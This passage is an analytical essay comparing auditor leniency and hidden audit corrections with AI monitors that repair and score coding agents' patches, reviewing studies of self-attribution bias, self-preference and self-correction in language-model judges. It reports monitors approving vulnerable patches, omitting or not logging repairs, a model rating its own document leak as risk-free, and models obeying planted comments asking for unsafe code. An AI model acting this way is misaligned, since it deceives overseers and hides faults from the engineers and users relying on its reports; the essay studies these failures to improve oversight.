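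In one version of the experiment, managers could send their auditor messages about how much they planned to steal, and could let the auditor see how much they actually stole in the first five rounds. Auditors in this version trusted their managers more than auditors who received no such signals did, and the managers took advantage by stealing more. Economic theory predicts that auditors will ignore these signals, since they didn't commit managers to anything later.

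King then let some of the auditors get to know each other before the game and warned them that the group would learn who had run up the largest damages. Their payoffs did not change. These auditors were less trusting, and the extra trust that managers had gained through their messages disappeared. King concludes that ties among auditors can cancel the bias that comes from contact with the client. He bases this on 44 pairs of students, 11 in each version of the game.

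An AI monitor may also read reassuring messages from the system it checks, such as a coding agent's note that it has tested a patch thoroughly. The developer can remove such notes before the monitor reads the patch. This is more direct than King's remedy, which depends on people's fear of losing face. There is no good reason to assume that a model has that fear.

### Which of these causes could exist in a model

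None of these experiments reproduces the job of a repairing monitor, which judges its own rewrite within minutes of making it. The closest, by Gramling and colleagues, deals with earlier advice. In several, students or other volunteers did simplified tasks for small sums, without the lawsuits, second reviews and long relationships of a real audit. The researchers also deliberately chose doubtful cases, where bias can affect judgement more than it can when a sum is plainly wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a cause of leniency can affect people than of how much leniency it produces in practice.

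Training rewards can influence a model as money influences a human auditor, and the private valuations in the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest a way to look for that influence. A developer could ask one copy of a monitor for its official report on a patch and another copy for an estimate that only an engineer will see. If the official report is more lenient, the monitor may be leaving out faults it found. If both are equally lenient, the monitor's judgement may be biased, or it may behave the same way whoever reads its answer.

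A model can show something like loyalty without having feelings about anyone. Moore and colleagues changed the verdicts of experienced auditors by changing who had hired them in a written scenario, and a developer's instructions can similarly specify whom a monitor works for. To test for this effect, the developer can give a monitor the same patches under two sets of instructions, one placing it on the team shipping the product and the other having it work for the customer, and compare how many it approves. Training could produce the same tendency if it rewards a model for satisfying its users, much as consulting rewarded cooperation with managers.

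Attachment to one's own work seems to need pride or a reputation, which a model may lack, but the explanation based on memory needs neither. If a monitor has just written a fix and an argument for it, both are still in its context when it scores the result, and they may influence the score as a person's earlier arguments influence a later judgement. Researchers have looked for this effect in models. They call it self-attribution bias, the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They have an advantage over researchers who study people, because they can present the same rewrite as the model's own work in one session and as another system's in the next, and the model will not remember which system wrote it.

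## Errors corrected before outsiders see them

Even an auditor with none of these biases can leave investors unaware of how bad a company's draft accounts were, because corrections are recorded in working papers that investors don't see. Similarly, a monitor that repairs outputs before release can leave its users unaware of how bad the original outputs were.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

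Suppose two coding agents each write 10,000 patches. Agent A gets 4% of them wrong, and its monitor catches three-quarters of the faulty patches. Agent B gets 2% wrong, and its monitor catches half. Both monitors correctly fix everything they catch.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty patches written | 400 | 200 |
| Caught and repaired | 300 | 100 |
| Released with the fault | 100 | 100 |
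| Residual failure rate | 1% | 1% |

Customers see the same 1% from both agents, but with a monitor as weak as B's, A would release 200 faulty patches.

A single agent can also get worse without anyone noticing. If an update raises its failure rate before correction from 2% to 4%, but a better monitor catches three-quarters of the faults instead of half, the failure rate after correction stays at 1%.

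A truthful count of repairs separates the two agents, at 300 against 100. But the count alone does not give the base failure rate, because a monitor that makes 300 repairs might be catching three-quarters of 400 faults or half of 600. It shows only that the agent wrote at least 300 faulty patches. The missing part is the faults that got through:

base failure rate = repairs ÷ outputs + residual failure rate.

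This gives 3% + 1% = 4% for agent A and 1% + 1% = 2% for agent B. The second term covers faults the monitor missed, so somebody has to estimate it by checking released patches. A second, independent monitor can help. If engineers check 1,000 released patches from each agent by hand, they should expect to find about ten faulty ones for each, though chance could easily make it four or sixteen. Their estimate of the base failure rate would fall between about 3.4% and 4.6% for A and between 1.4% and 2.6% for B, which is precise enough to tell the agents apart.

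All this depends on an honest log. If A's monitor recorded only 100 of its 300 repairs, the two agents would look identical again.

### Draft and audited accounts in China

Researchers can rarely see what auditors corrected, because companies usually publish only their final accounts. *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2016) examines how corrections during year-end audits change the profits that investors see, using data from China, where researchers have been able to study the adjustments.

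They found that audit adjustments make profits smoother, meaning they vary less from year to year, and more persistent, meaning this year's profit better predicts next year's. The earlier example of a January sale recorded in December shows why. Suppose a company earns £10 million in each of two years, but its managers record £2 million of the second year's profit in the first. The draft accounts show £12 million and then £8 million, and the correction restores £10 million for both.

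Researchers sometimes treat unusually smooth profits as a sign that managers are shifting income between years to hide bad years. Lennox and colleagues show that auditors' corrections of errors can also smooth profits. An outsider who sees only the final figures can't tell which caused the smoothness.

The adjustments also raised accrual quality, a measure of how well a company's accruals match its cash payments and receipts. They lowered accruals by more than they reduced the absolute size of accruals, which ignores whether a figure is positive or negative. For example, an auditor might cut one company's accruals from £3 million to £1 million and another's from −£1 million to −£3 million. Accruals fall by £2 million at both companies, but their average absolute size stays at £2 million. Changes like these don't show up in a study that looks only at absolute size, which is another reason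 for caution about the fee studies that used accruals to measure audit quality.

Many more companies report a tiny profit than a tiny loss, and researchers suspect that managers turn small losses into small profits. If auditors' adjustments were reversing this, the gap should be smaller in the audited accounts than in the drafts, but it was not. Auditors may have let these cases through, or managers may have avoided a loss by actually cutting spending.

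Chen, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *What client and auditor attributes are associated with auditors' decision to require*, found more direct evidence of leniency near a threshold. Auditors were generally more likely to lower profits when the draft contained high unusual accruals, and more likely to raise the tax a company owed when its tax rate looked low. But they were less likely to lower profits when the draft put the client just above the return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' funds) it needed for a stock listing or new share offering. Chen and colleagues conclude that auditors correct managers' bias but stop short of corrections that would severely harm the client.

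Developers could create a similar threshold for an AI monitor. For example, a company might launch a coding agent only if its monitor records a failure rate below 5%. A monitor that records most faults strictly might leave out doubtful ones when recording them would stop the launch. Engineers could check for this by seeing whether suspiciously many agents finish just under 5%.

The adjustments also varied with the signing auditors' rank, independence from the client and specialisation in its industry. A count of repairs therefore depends partly on who makes them. If one monitor makes 300 repairs to agent A's work and another makes 100 to agent B's, the difference may come from the monitors, so any report of the count should include an estimate of the faults each monitor missed.

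Lennox and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold outside China. The arithmetic of the January sale applies anywhere, but how often auditors insist on a correction probably depends on local law and their clients' power over them.

### When auditors had to publish weaknesses

An obvious remedy for hidden repairs is to make the checker publish what it finds. China did something similar when it required audits of companies' internal controls and made auditors publicly disclose the weaknesses they found. Lennox and Wu (2022), in *Mandatory Internal Control Audits, Audit Adjustments, and Financial Reporting Quality*, studied how this requirement affected the ordinary audit of companies' accounts. It reached different companies at different times, so its effects are easier to separate from general trends.

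Lennox and Wu argue that the requirement worsened conflicts between auditors and clients. Before it, a manager who accepted a correction lost some reported profit but wasn't publicly embarrassed. Afterwards, the correction could also help show that the company's controls were weak, which the auditor would have to tell investors. This gave managers more reason to dispute errors or make them harder to find, and auditors more reason to avoid the argument. They therefore expected auditors to detect and correct fewer errors in the draft accounts.

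Audit adjustments fell significantly after the requirement took effect. The reductions were associated with significantly more material misstatements in published accounts. Among clients whose adjustments did not fall, the requirement led to significantly fewer misstatements. The two effects offset each other, so the quality of published accounts did not improve on average.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Take 1,000 companies, 500 in each group, and suppose 10% of their drafts originally contain a serious error and auditors correct 60% of those errors.

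| | Faulty drafts | Corrected in the audit | Published with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustments do not fall: before | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Adjustments do not fall: after | 46 | 30 | 16 |
| Adjustments fall: before | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Adjustments fall: after | 50 | 26 | 24 |

In the first group, better controls prevent four errors and the auditors correct as many as before. In the second, the drafts contain as many errors as before, but the auditors correct four fewer. Investors receive 40 faulty sets of accounts both before and after the rule. A researcher who measured only the final accounts would conclude that the rule had done nothing, even though it had helped half the companies and harmed the other half.

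Better drafts would explain why there were fewer adjustments, but not why misstatements rose among the clients with fewer adjustments. A stronger objection is that each error an auditor happens to miss means one fewer adjustment and one more misstatement. Clients with fewer adjustments would therefore tend to have more misstatements even without a new rule. This may account for some of the contrast between the groups, though it doesn't explain why adjustments fell overall.

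### A rule that every repair must be disclosed

The Chinese evidence suggests that requiring AI monitors to disclose every repair could reduce the number of repairs without reducing the number of faults. Logging software can prevent a monitor from hiding its repairs, but cannot make it repair a fault it chose to let through.

The reward example used earlier shows the effect. A monitor earns 1 for a correct final output, and the grader misses 30% of faults, so letting a fault through earns 0.3 on average. Suppose the logs make silent repair impossible, each reported repair costs the monitor *k*, and every repair works. If the monitor thinks an output has a chance *q* of being faulty, repairing and reporting earns 1 − *k*, while passing it earns 1 − 0.7 × *q*. Repair therefore pays only when

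*q* > *k*/0.7.

With a small reporting penalty of 0.05, the monitor repairs anything it rates at least 7% likely to be faulty. If disclosure becomes more unwelcome and training raises the penalty to 0.35, the monitor repairs only what it rates more than 50% likely to be faulty. It will release an output that it estimates has a 40% chance of containing a security hole. It would have fixed that output if repairs could be silent and carry no penalty.

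People can produce the same result without changing the monitor's training. If a developer must tell its customers how many repairs the monitor makes, its managers may raise the score at which the monitor intervenes, decide not to count small rewrites as repairs, or switch to a monitor that finds less. Each choice lowers the reported number without anyone having to falsify it.

A disclosure rule may still be worth having, since misstatements fell at Chinese clients whose auditors kept correcting the drafts. But the number of disclosed repairs can't show whether such a rule works. When repairs fall, the system has probably improved if the residual failure rate also falls, but the monitor has probably become more lenient if that rate rises. Someone therefore has to keep checking a sample of released outputs after the rule takes effect.

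The amount of conflict also depends on who receives the report. In China the weaknesses became public, which gave managers a reason to resist. A private report to engineers who want to find faults would create less conflict, although customers and regulators would learn nothing from it.

### Admitting weak controls in the United States

The United States has a longer record of such disclosure. Section 404 of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to report each year on whether their company's financial controls work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. A material error that the auditor finds can be evidence that the controls don't work, even after the company corrects it.

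The rule has a large gap, because the reports describe the controls at the end of the year. The SEC points out in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) that a company may not have to report a weakness that it found and fixed within the same year. If an auditor discovers in August that sales staff can backdate invoices, and the company fixes the problem in October, the annual report can describe the controls as effective even though staff could backdate invoices for most of the year.

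Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested how often companies report the weaknesses they have. When a company reports sound controls, researchers normally can't tell whether the controls are sound or the company failed to find or admit weaknesses. Rice and Weber therefore studied companies that later restated their accounts and whose errors they could trace to weak controls. They examined the control reports that had accompanied the faulty accounts.

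Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The rest, along with their auditors, had described the controls as effective. The share that reported weaknesses also fell over time, so regulators could have mistaken worse reporting for better controls when reported weaknesses declined across all companies in the same years. A fall in repairs is similarly ambiguous, since it can come from a better agent or a more lenient monitor.

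The doubts remained in 2015, when Jeanette Franzel, a PCAOB board member, asked academics to investigate whether auditors were properly finding and disclosing all material weaknesses. Her request prompted a doctoral thesis by Calvin (2017).

The 32.4% figure covers only companies that later restated their accounts, so it does not show that companies hide two-thirds of all weaknesses. A company that admits a weakness knows where its accounts are likely to be wrong and may correct them before publication, in which case it never restates and never enters the sample. Suppose 1,000 companies have weak controls and 700 of them say so. If 5% of those 700 later restate, along with 25% of the other 300, the sample will contain 35 companies that admitted a weakness and 75 that did not. Only 32% of the sample would have admitted a weakness, although 70% of all companies with weak controls did. Rice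 and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies whose weak controls did not lead to a restatement.

We can learn more about incentives by comparing companies within the sample. Companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they were large, needed to raise money from outside or were clients of the largest audit firms. They were more likely to report if they were in poor financial health, had a history of reporting problems, had an auditor who put in more effort, or had recently changed auditors or managers. New auditors and managers have less reason to protect earlier work, and may gain from putting old problems on record before anyone can blame them for those problems.

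Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were also less likely to report weaknesses in their controls. De Simone and colleagues had attributed a similar pattern for tax services to companies fixing their controls in time. That explanation does not work for the companies in Rice and Weber's sample, whose controls were weak enough to let errors into the published accounts. Both findings may be right, because an auditor's advice might help many clients repair their controls but make those whose repairs fail less likely to report the weaknesses.

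It is unclear whether these auditors missed the weaknesses or found them and kept quiet. High fees might also reflect something else, such as complicated operations in which weaknesses are hard to find. But the result is a reason to be cautious about the small average effects in the fee studies, which mostly measured the final accounts. Other services could do more harm to what auditors disclose about a client's controls than to the accounts.

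### Whether admission costs more than silence

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examines what happened to these companies next. If the law works as intended, a company that restates its accounts after reporting sound controls should face harsher treatment than one that warned investors its controls were weak.

The sample contained 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses in their controls beforehand, according to *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, an American Accounting Association press release about the study. Of the other 525, 314 admitted weak controls when they restated. So only 30% of the companies that admitted a problem had warned anyone before restating.

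Rice and colleagues found no evidence that the silent companies suffered more. In most comparisons, the companies that had given a warning did worse:

- class action lawsuits were 5% to 10% more likely
- replacement of the chief executive or finance chief within a year was 15% to 26% more likely
- a change of auditor was 6% to 9% more likely
- enforcement action by the SEC was about 6% more likely, though the evidence for this was weaker

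These comparisons accounted for the size and duration of the misstatements and for how investors reacted to the restatement. The pattern held even where there was evidence of deliberate misstatement. Rice and colleagues suggest that a company that has reported a weakness can no longer plausibly say its managers were unaware of the problem, and that anyone who sues can use the report as evidence. "That's certainly no way to encourage the candor the law envisions," Weber said in the American Accounting Association release.

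Reporting a weakness may still benefit a company. The study covers only companies that went on to restate their accounts, so it leaves out those that reported a weakness, fixed it and avoided a restatement. The companies that gave warnings may also have been in worse shape in ways the researchers could not measure, particularly as Rice and Weber had found that companies in poor financial health were more likely to report weaknesses. And there is a fair argument for treating managers harshly if they knew about a weakness and still published wrong accounts. The harm to candour comes from the study's other finding, that companies faced no extra penalty for failing to look for weaknesses or to report them.

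Teams that run AI monitors could face the same incentive. Suppose faulty patches cause data breaches at two companies, and investigators search the logs for earlier warnings. The first company's monitor had reported 40 similar repairs, so the investigators blame the managers for ignoring them. The second company's monitor had fixed the same 40 faults without recording them, so the breach looks like bad luck. If only the first company's managers lose their jobs, other companies will learn to log fewer repairs. Investigators could reduce this incentive by treating a missing log as a failure in itself.

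### Errors corrected in later accounts

Companies can also correct an error quietly after publication if they judge it immaterial to the earlier accounts. They change the old figures when they print them beside the new ones in their next report, which accountants call a "little r" revision. If the error is material, the company has to issue a "Big R" restatement, which warns investors not to rely on the old accounts.

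Managers are the first to judge whether an error is serious or minor, and they have a reason to prefer minor, because correcting a minor error draws less attention. The number of Big R restatements is therefore a lower bound on the errors that auditors let through. It can fall because companies make fewer serious errors or because they classify more errors as minor.

Some companies have also quietly corrected their reports on controls. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compared 56 companies that reported material weaknesses only in an amended control report with 344 that reported them in their original 2004 report. The late reporters tended to be larger. They were more likely to use a Big Four audit firm, to need a restatement and to pay a higher share of their fees for non-audit services. Three of these patterns match Rice and Weber's findings.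 But both studies cover the early years of the rule, when managers and auditors were still learning how to apply it, and some of the late reports may have been honest mistakes.

For AI monitors, late corrections create a problem that logging before release does not solve. In the opening example, agent A released 100 faulty patches. Suppose its monitor later notices 60 of them and fixes them in the next version, and the developer describes the fixes as general improvements. An engineer who counts known failures then finds only 40 and adds the 300 logged repairs, for an estimate of 340 faults instead of 400. The monitor appears to have caught 88% of the faults before release, when it caught 75%. The record needs to show when each repair happened as well as what changed.

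### The 2026 proposal on audits of controls

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt most US listed companies from outside audits of their controls. Companies now generally need such an audit once their public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) reaches $700 million, and some smaller companies need one too. The proposal would raise the threshold to $2 billion and exempt every newly listed company for its first five years, whatever its size. The SEC estimates that this would exempt 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that now need the audit. The companies that the proposal would still treat as large account for 93.5% of the market's public float.

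The SEC's proposal would remove only the independent opinion on exempt companies' controls. Auditors would still audit these companies' accounts and ask for corrections. Managers would still have to maintain the controls and tell investors how well they work, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) explains. An AI monitor under a similar rule would keep repairing errors but would no longer have to report publicly on the system that made them.

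The main argument for the change is cost. The SEC cites a 2025 study by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office, which found that audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year 98 companies lost their exemption, probably in part because of the extra audit. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to have their controls audited in 2024. That suggests most think the audit costs more than it is worth to them, although the SEC concedes that companies may ignore benefits to others, such as greater confidence in the market.

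The evidence on what investors would lose is mixed. In a 2011 study, SEC staff concluded that auditors' tests generally revealed weaknesses that managers had not disclosed. But in a 2024 working paper that the SEC also cites, McCallen and colleagues compared low-revenue companies that the SEC exempted from the audit in 2020 with companies that still had it. They found no significant difference afterwards in the weaknesses managers reported or in the quality of the accounts. The companies the current proposal would exempt are much larger, so neither result applies directly to them.

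Figures on the weaknesses companies now report are also hard to interpret. From 2021 to 2024, managers reported weak controls at about 5% of companies in the SEC's largest category, 16% in the middle one and 42% in the smallest, where companies don't need an outside audit of their controls. Managers of small companies are evidently willing to report weaknesses without an auditor's opinion, but small companies also have weaker controls, so we can't tell from the 42% how many don't report theirs. Reporting weak controls also doesn't guarantee that a company will fix them. Of the companies in the smallest category that reported weak controls in 2024, 69% had done so four years in a row.

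Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC in July that it should not adopt the proposal in its current form. He objects that the five-year exemption would cover companies that are neither small nor inexperienced. GE Vernova, for example, has a public float of $144 billion and already has its controls audited, but would become exempt because it separated from General Electric too recently. Audit firms also have a financial reason to oppose the plan, because they are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees, according to Umesh (2026) in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. Public comments were due by July 20, and the SEC had not adopted the proposal by late October.

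Lennox and Wu's findings can be used to argue for or against ending the auditor's report on controls. If public reports on controls make auditors and clients fight over corrections, ending the auditor's report might lead to more corrections and better accounts at some companies. But it could make the accounts worse at companies where the requirement had reduced misstatements without reducing adjustments. American companies do not publish their draft accounts, so if the SEC adopts the rule, researchers relying on public records will see its effect on the errors that remain but not on the number that auditors correct.

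## Experiments on language models that judge their own work

### The same patch in two places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge their own actions more leniently. The researchers kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a model rated a code patch in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other versions, the patch appeared in the model's own previous turn, or the model wrote and rated it in a single reply.

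In one task, the models wrote patches for real software problems, and each project's own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers scored the models' ratings of the patches by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ratings give 1.

The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The share of pairs that the model ranked wrongly therefore rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%. The ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones, so a developer could not have corrected for the increase just by raising the pass mark.

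For a security test, the researchers planted code comments that posed as instructions from the project's maintainers and asked for unsafe code, including database commands like the one in the search-box example. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, so every patch contained a vulnerability. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own work.

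In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but as 0 when it had leaked the document itself earlier. Reversals from low to high were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating risky code did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling a model who had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. The bias came from the patch's place in the conversation, so a developer can avoid much of it by copying the patch into a new conversation. Some developers may still prefer to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation because it is simple and saves money by reusing text the model has already processed.

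### Why fixed examples overrate a monitor

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. Khullar and colleagues found that such tests can miss the bias, which was strongest when the model had really written what it was rating. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the same conversation formats contained another model's patches.

Suppose a developer wants a monitor to approve no more than 2% of faulty patches. On a fixed test set, the monitor approves 2% of them with a pass mark of 7 out of 10, and another 10% score 5 or 6. The developer then has the monitor check its own patches. If it rates faulty patches two points higher than before, it approves 12% of them. The developer would not learn this from the test set, however many examples it contained.

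The bias did not appear in every test. When the researchers presented essays the models had not written as the models' own, seven of the ten models became stricter on average. Gemma 3 became stricter by 2.4 points out of ten, while Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the largest shift toward leniency, at 0.7 points. The researchers did find some leniency in computer-use scenarios that the models had not produced either. All the tasks were short, so the size of the effect in an hours-long coding session is unknown.

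A later paper, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found that labels can also affect models' judgments. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients, such as characters and events, from a list of 200, then rated one another's selections. Because every ingredient was already written, no model could recognise its own prose.

A judge first rated unlabeled selections. The researchers paired selections with about equal ratings, and then told the judge that each one was its own or another language model's. This table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

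| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the ratings by about 0.4 points, while the real author made almost no difference. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because 0.4 points is about 7% of the scale's range, and the half-point spread that Khullar and colleagues considered weak is 5% of theirs. Labels probably have a small effect, which may be easier to detect in judgements of taste. For code, the work's position in the conversation had a much larger effect.

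### Preferring one's own answers

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, which *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts by people or other models. Self-preference involves comparing different texts, so a model may favour its own text because that text is better. It can also favour that text without recognising it as its own.

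*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates these possibilities by using tasks with answers that can be checked. Much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate, because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge prefers its own worse answer, appeared mostly on tasks that the judge did badly. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers than weaker ones but favoured their own wrong answers more. Unlike self-attribution bias, harmful self-preference shrank when the judge reasoned at length before giving its verdict.

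A judge can also seem to favour its own work because it is uncertain. If it can't solve a hard problem, it may choose a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it, and sometimes that answer will be its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. According to Chae and colleagues, the study attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to this uncertainty.

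In the researchers' own experiment, seven of the ten judges gave their own unlabelled selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same rating, the judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points.

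Models that judge ordinary text still seem to favour their own output somewhat. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares a model's ranking of its own medical answer with a panel of other models' ranking of the same answer, to control for quality. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding them would not have helped. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias was stronger where judges recognised an output as their own, especially in coding.

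A new conversation does not remove self-preference, because the text stays the same. A monitor's rewrite reflects its own idea of a good patch, so it may still favor that patch in a later session with no record of having written it. Given the 2025 finding about harmful self-preference, a monitor that does not understand a security hole well enough to fix it may also be the most likely to approve its own bad fix. A second model is a better safeguard than a second session, provided that it doesn't share the same misunderstanding.

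### Errors that a model corrects only for others

The self-correction blind spot is a model's failure to correct an error in its own output that it would correct in someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors, such as the claim that 1 + 1 = 3, either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. If a model corrects the user but not itself, a lack of arithmetic ability can't explain the difference.

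Tsui measured the blind spot as

1 − (success with the error in the model's own turn ÷ success with the error in the user's turn).

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error came from the user, but 28% of the time when the error was in its own turn, would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average blind spot across 14 openly available models was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial sums to real mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

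The likely cause is training data. Developers train ordinary chat models on example conversations in which the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In collections produced by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 to 170 such words. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, without training. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76%.

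These 14 models did not reason before answering, so current reasoning models may do better. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes methods for training self-correction directly. Unlike the models in this test, a monitor has instructions to look for errors. The 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how many faults a self-monitor would miss.

Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the models saw their own errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model that reviewed its work afresh would therefore miss most of the errors it had left there, perhaps because it does not know the right answer. The blind spot is large for errors that researchers plant, but removing it would help much less with the errors models actually make.

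### From author to repairer

A monitor that edits a patch becomes its co-author. If it then scores the new version in the same conversation, the edit appears in one of its own earlier turns, as in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, so we can reasonably expect the same leniency. But those experiments tested models that judged their own work, whereas a repairing monitor starts by finding fault with someone else's. Having just criticised the patch, it might stay critical, or it might consider the matter settled once it has dealt with the fault it noticed.

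An older paper, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), contains the closest test of repeated repair and scoring. It had models translate sentences, criticise the translations, rewrite them and score the results, for up to ten rounds. The models kept a rewrite only if they scored it higher than the previous version. This resembles the scoring loop in RAIL Guard.

In one example, GPT-4 had to translate a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice. Its first attempt mentioned "four rats", and both GPT-4 and a human rater gave it −11 on a scale from −25 to 0. After two rewrites the sentence still had four rats, and the human still gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0. Over a sample of 50 translations, GPT-4's scores were 8.1 points too high at the start and 14.6 points too high after ten rounds. The human scores did not measurably improve.

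Part of this inflation would occur even with an impartial judge. If a judge's scores contain random errors and it keeps a rewrite only when the score goes up, it will tend to keep versions it has overrated. This rule can't explain the inflation at the start, but the judge might be generous to all translations. The study did not test this by comparing the models' scores for their own work with their scores for others' work. The result is still a serious warning about loops that run until the monitor's own score is high enough. Larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

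Three experiments from 2026 come closer to current practice and are more reassuring, though each leaves out part of the repairing monitor's job.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. Models wrote texts that broke a simple rule, such as including a given word or avoiding commas. A program confirmed the fault and found an edit that fixed it without breaking another rule. Then either the model that wrote the text, in its original conversation, or a different model, in a new conversation, decided whether to accept the edit.

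Authors rejected 15.3% of these valid edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When authors did reject an edit, they almost always pointed to a flaw. One objected that an edit had added the required name to a limerick but spoiled the rhyme scheme. The sample was only 85 drafts, and the other models rejected between 9% and 44% of the edits depending on whose drafts they judged. The result suggests that a coding agent won't necessarily resist a monitor's correction to its work. It doesn't show how a monitor would judge a correction it wrote itself.

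*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) found that a model judged its own work too harshly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and then either the same model or one from another family reviewed the solutions. The model caught 85% of its own wrong answers but also rejected 35% of its right ones. The outside reviewer caught 56% of the wrong answers and rejected 2% of the right ones. About 16% of the outside reviewer's replies were unreadable and counted as approvals, which lowers both of its figures, but by far too little to explain the gap in false rejections. The reviewer saw only the problem and the end of the solution, so the test is closer to the baseline of Khullar and colleagues than to a follow-up question in the same conversation.

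*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews done in the original conversation with reviews done in a new one. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The score in this table, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that were real errors.

| Type of review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New conversation, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
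| One review in the original conversation | 27.1% |
| A second review in the original conversation | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new conversation was significantly better than reviewing a second time in the old one, but not significantly better than reviewing once. This matters for a monitor that has checked and repaired a patch and is about to check it again. However, the evidence is weak. Song had to exclude one of the three runs of single reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved the results, and the original outputs of the other runs are also missing.

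None of these experiments has a monitor repair another system's output and then judge the repair. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reviewers rewrite other models' code, but measured whether the final programs worked, not how the reviewers rated them. A direct test would give a monitor faulty patches from another model and ask it to fix them. The monitor would then score each fix in the same conversation, in a new one, and next to a fix by a third model. The project's tests would show which fixes worked. Comparing the scores with each other and with the test results would show whether high scores came from self-attribution bias, self-preference or good repair.

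### Using a fix to test a flag

Supporters of repair argue that having to write a fix makes a checker more careful. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on correct and faulty versions of short programs. They asked the models for a yes-or-no verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with both an explanation and a fix.

Asking for explanations and fixes made most of the models stricter. On one set of programs, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 59% when it also had to explain and 73% when it also had to supply a fix. The share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. On the same set, four of the five models wrongly rejected more correct programs when asked for a fix as well as an explanation, and four of the five accepted fewer faulty ones.

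This is the opposite of a monitor ignoring faults to avoid having to fix them. But the effect seems to be mainly a lower threshold for reporting faults, which catches more real faults and raises more false alarms. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the fix, so the models had not yet learned anything from writing one. The experiment therefore tests how expecting to make a repair affects a checker, and provides little evidence about knowledge spillover.

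A proposed fix is more useful once someone runs it. Nearly half of the wrong rejections claimed a logic error, often without giving any input that would make the program fail, and another 14% cited a requirement the model had invented. Jin and Chen therefore ran the original program and the proposed fix on the same tests. If the original passed and the fix failed, or both passed and gave the same results, they overruled the rejection. If the original failed and the fix passed, they upheld it. If both failed, they let the model reconsider.

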